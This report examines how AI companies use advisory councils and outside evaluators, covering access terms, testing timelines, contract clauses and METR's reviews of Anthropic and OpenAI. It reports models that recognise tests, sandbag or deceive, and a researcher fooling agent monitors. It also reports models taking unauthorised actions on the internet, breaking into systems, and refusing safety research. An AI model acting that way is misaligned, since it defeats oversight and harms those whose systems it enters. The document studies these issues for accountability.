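The board used this authority after Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021. It upheld the suspension but found that Meta's rules gave no basis for making it indefinite. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Meta chose a two-year suspension. In 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised the company for announcing these changes hastily and for publishing no assessment of their effect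 on human rights, but it had no power to reverse them. The board still operates, with money that Meta has paid into a trust.

### A commission with a narrow question

A company can also limit the subjects on which it asks a council for advice. In April 2025, while the attorneys general were examining its restructuring, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise its non-profit on philanthropy. Most of the advisers, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a large health foundation, had long careers in Californian public life. Critics questioned the timing because Californian charities were then urging the state's attorney general to intervene, and a commission of respected local figures might soften that opposition.

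The commission finished its report in July 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profit and community groups, which may well have been a direct response to its advice. But the critics mainly cared about who would control OpenAI, while the company had asked the commission how the non-profit should spend its money. Ross later joined the expert council on well-being. That helps explain why critics may see such bodies as one small group of approved advisers, although nothing suggests that Ross was lenient with the company in January.

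### What makes advice harder to ignore

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how a company could set up such a body. It presents options for the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It doesn't recommend a single best design, because a board that reviews model releases needs different powers from one that comments on a company's principles.

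A company that controls a council's membership can quietly shape the advice it receives by choosing agreeable experts at the start or not renewing difficult ones. At Meta, trustees formally appoint the Oversight Board's members and cannot remove them because of how they ruled. OpenAI could easily adopt a weaker protection by giving members fixed terms and explaining why anyone leaves early.

A council's advice is harder for a company to follow once the company has announced its plan. Before Altman's post, OpenAI could have dropped the erotic mode without anyone outside noticing. Afterwards, following the council's advice meant breaking a public promise, and Altman had reportedly suggested that the feature would help growth and revenue. Smith's announcement put Axon in a similar position. A council that first sees a plan after the chief executive has announced it needs a much stronger argument,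 because it is asking the company to reverse a public decision.

Deciding whether to make the advice public is harder. OpenAI's advisers gained most of their outside influence through a leak, but leaks are unreliable. Routine publication would let customers, courts and journalists use the advice, but it could also make experts more guarded and give the company a reason to ask only safe questions. Publishing the advice some months after each decision would avoid part of that problem, but it would be too late to affect the decision.

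Requiring a company to answer advice in writing restricts it less than requiring it to follow the advice. Meta can still reject a policy recommendation, but it has to do so on the record. If OpenAI had owed its council a written reply in January, it would have had to say how it planned to prevent emotional dependence, or admit that it had no plan. Such replies would also help outsiders judge a council's influence, because they would record what the company intended before it changed course.

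Resignation is the one penalty every adviser can impose, and it harms the company most when well-known members leave together and explain why. But each adviser can use it only once. Axon's advisers lost their access to the company when they resigned, and Axon was free to recruit others, so in Hirschman's terms, exit ended their chance to use voice. If OpenAI's advisers had resigned, they would have given up their influence over features such as Trusted Contact. Staying was reasonable for anyone who thought those features might save lives, but it also let OpenAI keep citing the council as evidence of its care.

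### The case for advice that does not bind

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping the final decision. Directors, unlike an outside psychologist, answer to courts and shareholders for what the company does. Experts in one subject may also give too little weight to other subjects. A council on well-being is well placed to judge whether a chatbot could make people dependent, but it has no special authority on how much freedom adults should have, which was Altman's main argument for the feature.

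Binding power could also make the advice worse. A company that had to obey its council would probably choose more cautious members, ask them narrower questions and show them less of its unfinished work. Meta lets its Oversight Board make binding decisions on individual posts, where a bad ruling does limited damage, but keeps control of general policy. OpenAI does accept binding decisions on releases, but from the safety committee of its own foundation, whose members also have duties to the organisation.

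These arguments are fairly persuasive about who should decide, but they are much weaker as reasons for consulting experts after an announcement or leaving their objections unanswered. OpenAI could have shown its council the plan in October, replied to the objections in writing and still launched the feature.

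## On what terms do outside evaluators get access to AI models?

Outside evaluators need access to the model itself, and the company usually sets the conditions. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody has settled how much is enough.

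Where access is voluntary, a company can stop granting it. In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved users without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first major model the institute had missed. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic did not publicly explain the difference. OpenAI had let the institute test its new model, GPT-6 Astra, shortly before. Governments can also interrupt access, as the United States did in June when it temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, cutting off foreign users.

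### Agreeing what to test

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work by outside evaluators. Some use their own methods to test for a risk, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Others review experiments that OpenAI has run. Specialists, such as biologists, try the model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys about how much it helped.

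OpenAI had outsiders review its own experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to run those experiments, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing the reviewers its methods and results. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. The drawback of a review is that outsiders mostly see the experiments the company thought of running.

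The question that a company and an evaluator agree on may also be narrower than readers assume. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, reproduces findings from METR, a non-profit evaluator. (A system card is the report on testing that a company publishes with a model.) METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, and noted that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work was therefore an evaluation, not an audit, though it appears in the chapter where Anthropic applies its own thresholds.

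### Confidentiality and security

An evaluator normally signs a non-disclosure agreement before it sees anything. METR sorts its information into six levels of secrecy, with unreleased models at the most restricted end. Only the researchers working on a model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them against betting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge of, and against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, since an outsider could work out by elimination which models it does have.

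Restrictions on what evaluators may say protect the company, but they also limit public debate, because some of the people who know most about an unreleased model can say very little about it. METR's staff, for example, may use only public information when they comment on AI developers. METR's policy also asks them to avoid sweeping statements about any one developer, though they can still make specific, documented criticisms.

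The evaluator also has to keep intruders out. METR restricts most of its services to approved devices and takes security advice from outside specialists. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies check an evaluator's security before granting access, and that logins expire automatically when the work ends. Forgotten accounts are a particular worry because an intruder could keep using one without either organisation noticing.

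### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on which version of the model it gets and what comes with it.

| What the evaluator receives | What it can find out | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product | How the model treats users and whether its safeguards hold | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A model with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Why the model behaved as it did |
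| The model's visible reasoning | Whether a failure looks like inability or deliberate underperformance | Anything the model does not write out |
| Internal documents and interviews | How the company tested the model and uses it | Anything the company leaves out |
| The model's internal workings | Signs of a hidden goal, or that the model has recognised a test | Signals that researchers cannot yet interpret |

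Suppose a model refuses all 100 of an evaluator's questions about making a biological weapon. If the evaluator has access only to the ordinary product, they cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answers. If a version without safeguards answers 80 of the questions well, the safeguards are the main protection, and the evaluator should find out how easily someone could get past them.

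Companies can remove safeguards to different degrees. A filter sits outside the model and blocks certain requests or answers. With the filter off, the model may still refuse requests because the company trained it to. A "helpful-only" model also lacks that training and will attempt any request. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared companies' practices in late 2025, partly from their survey answers. Google had given outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro a version with the filters off. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported sharing helpful-only or similarly unrestricted models. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or the DeepSeek and Alibaba models in the comparison.

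OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought during testing, so that they could look for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Ordinary users often see only a summary of it, if anything.

Information from inside the company can matter more to an evaluator than its own tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and background knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own. The information it relied on gave METR a much broader picture than it could have built itself in the time available, but it had to trust Anthropic to report the scores fully and accurately. METR also used a source that it could not disclose, so readers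 cannot check all of its reasoning.

### How long evaluators get

In 2025 and early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had pre-release access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for seven days, Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model gathered the quotations and miclchen spot-checked them, so a few could be wrong. METR separately confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and the Future of Life Institute gives the same starting date for Sonnet 4.5 as miclchen does.

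The table adds two more recent releases. The entry for Claude Fable 5 comes from SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, and those for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's system card and TNW.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
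| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
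| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Interim results after about 2 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

Many companies never disclose a duration, so these cases may not be typical. The durations are also hard to compare, because a week of access may include time the evaluator spends setting up. They aren't evidence of a steady decline, since the evaluators and their tasks differ. But most of the windows are short by the standard of the EU's code, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. METR had half that minimum for Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had less than a sixth of it for Opus 4.6. Companies reported some longer windows to the Future of Life Institute, between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five for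 xAI's Grok 4. Those figures are hard to check because neither company named its evaluators.

Short testing periods limit what evaluators can responsibly conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take considerable time. The UK institute did report on Fable 5, and found a way past some of the model's safeguards within hours. But it warned that it had worked in a "compressed testing window" and that the time it needed did not measure the safeguards' strength.

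Starting earlier creates another difficulty, because the company may keep changing the model. The UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final safeguards before launch. An evaluator needs two periods of access, a long one with an early version and a shorter one to check whatever the company changed.

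### Review, publication and OpenAI's contracts

The company usually reads the test results before anyone else does. It may summarise them in its system card, let the evaluator publish a report, or both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries so they can check the facts, but that it has the final say on what goes into the system card. Google staff rated the severity of what outside testers found in Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote the reports themselves. Anthropic let evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 publish after a review that could lead to redactions.

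OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. The excerpts refer to the evaluator as "Supplier" in some places and "Receiving Party" in another, so they probably come from more than one agreement, and a given evaluator may not have signed them all.

One clause lets the evaluator use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Both purposes are sensible, especially when a report describes a way past safeguards that the company has not yet fixed. But the published clause does not say that OpenAI can refuse only on those two grounds. It also sets no deadline for a decision, so a slow answer when a release is a week away would have much the same effect as a refusal.

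Under the contracts, OpenAI's confidential information also includes anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Each version of a model counts separately. For example, an evaluator might test an early version and a helpful-only version in July, then the public version after its launch in August. OpenAI allows evaluators to publish independent tests of the public version without approval. But the July results, which may well be the most revealing, could stay confidential after the launch because OpenAI may never release the versions tested then.

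The terms of the contract are also confidential, so an evaluator could not tell its readers that OpenAI had the power to block its report unless OpenAI gave permission. OpenAI has evidently given that permission at least once. METR's report on GPT-5 opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. The confidentiality clause also matters less now that OpenAI has published the excerpts.

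In one agreement, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses information. That is a long time in this industry. Anything OpenAI told an evaluator about GPT-5 in July 2025 would stay confidential until July 2027, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. Trade secrets, however, stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes care to protect. A training method could easily qualify, but it is less clear whether a failed safety test would. The excerpt does not include a rule for who decides, so a cautious evaluator would probably ask OpenAI first. Even after two years, the separate requirement for written approval may apply.

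An evaluator may disclose confidential information if a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no similar exception for warning a government or the public about an urgent danger, though other parts of the contracts, or the law, might provide one.

### METR's 2026 pilot

METR negotiated different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information could be published, METR wrote a single public report on all four.

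None of the companies had the right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, such as the one for GPT-5, a company could have stopped publication. The pilot also avoided the rush before a launch because it examined companies over a fixed period instead of examining a single model.

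The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. For example, if a company had told METR how much AI was speeding up its research but withheld the figure from publication, METR could still have written that the effect was large, but readers would have had to take its word for it. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted.

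A company could also leave the pilot for any reason, such as unhappiness with its private report, without the public learning that it had taken part. This option lasted until the company approved some of its non-public information for the public report. METR offered it partly to protect its working relationships. Four companies completed the pilot, but outsiders cannot tell from the public report whether any others started it. Publishing a list of participants at the start would solve this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

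The pilot was still an improvement on requiring approval, because a company that stayed to the end could remove facts about itself but could not change METR's conclusions. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

### How much deeper should access go?

Evaluators have a strong technical reason to ask for more access, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's reasoning, which evaluators cannot do if they can only send questions and read answers. Removing passages where o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages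 lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not always enough either. Anthropic studied the internal states of a model called Mythos Preview and found signs that it had recognised a test in 6.5 per cent of cases, but this appeared in its written reasoning in only 0.8 per cent. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the unedited reasoning, models with fewer safeguards, permission to retrain a model, and access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. It also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this, but the experiments support its case, at least for tests of deception. An evaluator measuring whether a model can write working malware would probably benefit more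 from a version without safeguards and two more weeks of testing.

The companies worry most about leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues, who rate how much each type of access could contribute to different harms, rate the ability to read a model's internal workings as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and the ability to change them as a high risk for tampering and for removing safeguards. Every type of access carries some risk, since a thief can train an imitation even on a model's ordinary answers.

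Trade secrets can also leak without anyone copying the model. Hurel and colleagues consider access to training data a high risk because it could show a competitor how to build a similar model. Deeper access also takes staff time. METR thanked employees at all four companies for the substantial effort they put into its pilot. Before a launch, many of the engineers who could help an evaluator are presumably busy with the release.

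Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on three workshops, consultations with experts and published research. Google supported the project. They call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical, and many of their examples don't involve third-party evaluation. The closest example is the LLaMA leak, but Meta had given out copies of the whole model, which few evaluators need. The risks are plausible and the possible losses very large, but there is little public evidence that evaluators have caused such leaks.

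The two sides may be closer than their terms suggest. Hurel and colleagues divide access into three levels: "black-box" access means sending questions and reading answers, "grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and "white-box" access covers everything, including the weights. Apollo calls its proposal white-box, but unedited reasoning, retraining and selected activations are all grey-box on this scale, and an evaluator could have them without holding a copy of the model.

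Both also favour letting evaluators work in a closed environment that prevents them from exporting anything sensitive. They would still have to agree on who may monitor the work. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log evaluators' sessions and review their questions for signs of theft. But a company that keeps the questions could train its next model to answer them, which would make the test worthless. The EU's code bars companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's tests without permission, and several companies already offer not to retain them. Recording who connected, when, and how much data left the system might catch most thefts without revealing the questions.

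## Do outside evaluations change what companies do?

AI companies have corrected reports, improved tests and repaired safeguards after outsiders found problems. But there is no public record of an outside evaluator's finding, on its own, delaying or stopping a model's release. This fits the prediction that companies make concessions more readily when doing so does little harm to their business.

| Effect | Clearest documented case | Evidence that outsiders caused it |
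|---|---|---|
| A report corrected | Anthropic revised its report on sabotage risk in March 2026 | Strong, because METR published reviews of both versions |
| A test improved | OpenAI changed its gpt-oss experiments in 2025 | Strong, because OpenAI and METR agree on most of the changes |
| A safeguard repaired | OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards | Fairly strong, though the UK institute could not properly test the final version |
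| A release delayed | None from an evaluator's finding alone | None |
| A release stopped | None from an evaluator's finding alone | None; press reports attribute the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's internal testing |

Outside evaluators had few chances to find anything in 2024. A writer on an AI safety forum argued that year that companies barely used them. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The writer knew of only one recent case of a company sharing a model with an evaluator before release, when Google gave the UK institute limited access.

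That description is now out of date. METR published pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The forum writer also doubted that companies would let an outside test decide whether they could release a model unless the law required it, and that doubt still looks justified.

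### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

The review of gpt-oss is the best-documented case of outsiders improving a company's tests. OpenAI was testing whether retraining could raise the model to "High" capability in biology or hacking, the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. METR (2025) and other reviewers read an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini.

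OpenAI limited METR to recommendations about catastrophic risk that suggested either further tests or better ways of drawing out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. It made 17 recommendations within these limits.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
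|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted eight of its 17 recommendations, while OpenAI says it adopted nine. The difference may be a request for clear criteria, which METR considers only partly met. An adoption rate of about half understates METR's influence, because OpenAI adopted five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as urgent and only three of the other eleven. METR was also fairly generous in its counting. It counted its request for graphs showing how results in biology and hacking improved with more computing power as met, although OpenAI supplied them for only one evaluation.

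Several urgent requests involved ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have affected whether a model counted as High. When METR asked for further checks, OpenAI moved to a corrected version, because the old one had exaggerated models' abilities, and reran every model. This lowered the estimate of danger. OpenAI also added biology procedures with deliberate errors to the retraining data, which should have made the experiment more demanding and could have raised the estimate. Both changes made the result more trustworthy.

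OpenAI refused to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, saying that it uses a "holistic process" that considers test results, possible threats and the available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI also did not adopt METR's one suggestion about safeguards, which METR considered low priority. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had invited such suggestions.

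The changes did not alter the main result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's published study, found that the retrained models scored below o3 overall on the company's internal tests, and o3 was itself below the High threshold. OpenAI was already preparing to release gpt-oss, and it did so. The outsiders' contribution was better evidence for that release, which was still useful because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

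### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the dangers from its models are low. METR first reviewed one in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the danger of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the company was leaving out.

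The next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, shows more clearly what a review can change. Anthropic shared it on 11 February 2026, METR sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report on 3 March. In response, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

One significant criticism from METR was that Anthropic's argument focused mainly on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, although dangerous goals might also arise at other stages. METR had also asked Anthropic to explain more clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could disprove. METR expected the public report to include these improvements to the argument, which did not involve changes to the model or its safeguards.

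METR's more demanding criticisms remained after the revision. It still thought that Opus 4.6 might behave well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. It recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of its internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10 per cent. It also wanted Anthropic to restore an assumption from the 2025 report that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. Without that assumption, the case that Claude could do little damage inside another AI company was much weaker.

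METR also objected to a survey of 16 employees that Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first said it probably could or already did. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. While reviewing a second report that relied on the survey, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question a second time.

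METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) records that METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add the word "modest" to its description of the technical improvements the survey had asked about. But the survey had a bigger flaw that correcting the count could not fix. Its lowest possible answer was a chance below 50 per cent, so employees who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as those who thought it was 49 per cent.

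Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate AI research, but METR also raised the broader objection that AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had an updated threshold for automated AI research, and the company was publicly reporting how much AI had accelerated its work. These changes fit METR's advice, but Anthropic had been watching for acceleration before the May review and might have made them anyway.

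Two further reviews covered the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made minor edits to their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

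These reviews don't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that a model was too dangerous. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is serious enough to make METR reject a report's main conclusion, and it found no critical problems in its March or May review. It agreed with Anthropic partly because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks or months without a major incident. In May METR added that, without such outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some problems critical. A review finished before the release would not have had this evidence, so it might have been much harsher.

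### Safeguards repaired after outside testing

Government evaluators have prompted repairs more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had strengthened safeguards after testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of that work took place before release. The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 also led to repairs. Such repairs usually disrupt a company less than a delay would, because engineers can often block a newly discovered attack without retraining the whole model.

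Outsiders have also tested the systems that companies use to monitor AI agents working on company computers. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR has not verified this.

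Companies made some changes only after something had gone wrong. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Five days earlier Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during other tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the following month in response to both disclosures, so the institute's report was only part of the reason for them.

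A company can uncover problems while preparing for an outside review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's review, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

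### Releases delayed or stopped

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping a finished model over safety. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Press reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's internal testing.

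Outsiders may still have influenced it indirectly. Evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR had been testing OpenAI's models for deception for some time, and their work may have helped OpenAI decide what to look for. If one of them also tested GPT-6.1 Astra, it might never be able to disclose its findings or say whether they helped stop the release, because OpenAI's published contract terms treat results from an unreleased model as confidential.

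The two known delays of 2026 are not clear evidence of evaluators' influence either. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the Trump administration, not an evaluator. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was meant to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, the same kind of problem that the UK institute had reported in August. The institute's report may well have contributed, but Anthropic had also found similar behaviour itself. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 even though the UK institute had got past some of its safeguards within hours.

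### Why influence is hard to see

A company's early drafts would show what a review changed, but OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. METR's summary of the gpt-oss review originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published version of OpenAI's study, in a passage on how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference, and METR did. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it removed the kind of evidence that would show readers how the study had changed.

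Companies can also make a change without explaining it publicly. Anthropic's earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially when the UK institute tested them, and Opus 4.6 refused much less often. Anthropic told METR privately what caused the improvement, and METR withdrew a criticism as a result. The public still can't tell whether the institute's tests prompted the change.

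Companies sometimes withhold evidence for an evaluation's main finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help rivals go faster.

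METR could still reveal some of what Anthropic had left out. In August the company told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report added that the true speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In this case an outside review gave the public a less reassuring picture, whether or not it changed anything inside Anthropic.

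Late testing reduces evaluators' influence and makes it harder to detect. A few days before a launch, engineers may be able to block one method of attack, but they probably can't retrain a model that tends to deceive its users. The results may also be published long after the company receives them. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text. Readers cannot see what Anthropic did with the findings in between.

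When METR reviews a risk report, it publishes one review of the version it originally received and another of the corrected version, with a list of the criticisms it dropped. This helps readers see which corrections followed its comments. METR also favours assessing companies at regular intervals instead of before each launch. That would give a company more time to act on a serious finding, but it would be harder to connect a decision with an assessment made months earlier.

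## Can an evaluator stay independent of the company it depends on?

Most evaluators need things that only AI companies can give them, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they judge. They may depend on a company for money, access to its models, future work and their employees' careers. METR, for example, can publish two versions of a review only because Anthropic shows it a draft and responds to its comments.

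This dependence can distort a report without anyone lying, because testing a model involves dozens of small decisions that honest people could make either way. Suppose that four days before a launch, a model has completed 14 of 50 hacking tasks, and faulty test software may explain eight of the failures. The evaluator can report a success rate of 28 per cent, or fix the software and repeat the eight tasks, which might raise the rate to 44 per cent. Either choice is defensible, but an evaluator that hopes to work with the company again may find it slightly easier to justify the lower figure. If a dozen decisions favour the company in this way, the report can mislead even though every sentence in it is true. This gradual shift in an outsider's judgement is called capture.

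### Money, access, future work and careers

Money influences an evaluator most when the evaluator could not pay its staff without a particular client, because it will then find it hard to turn down a badly designed job. If the company offers three days of testing instead of three weeks, or excludes the most worrying use of the model, the evaluator may accept and list the limitations in its report. Its findings will be accurate but less useful than those from a better-designed test.

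An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company to give it access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged that its future as an evaluator would depend partly on whether companies were "keen to work with us" and would provide the necessary access. An evaluator in that position may soften its wording or save its objections for the problems it considers most serious. Either compromise can be sensible, because an evaluator that loses access can't find later problems.

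The prospect of future work can influence an evaluator even when the fee for its current job is safe and the company makes no threats. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 for each test and expects to test three more models that year. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing all three contracts by 20 percentage points, writing it would reduce the evaluator's expected income by $180,000.

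The problem grows when the evaluator sells the company other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed with it. The consulting firm Accenture, one of Anthropic's current evaluators, may have a similar conflict. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train to use Claude, and Accenture would help its clients adopt it. Accenture can separate its evaluators from its sales staff, but the firm still gains when customers trust Claude.

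Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is easy to check, but operational dependence is much harder to avoid because an evaluator cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's help.

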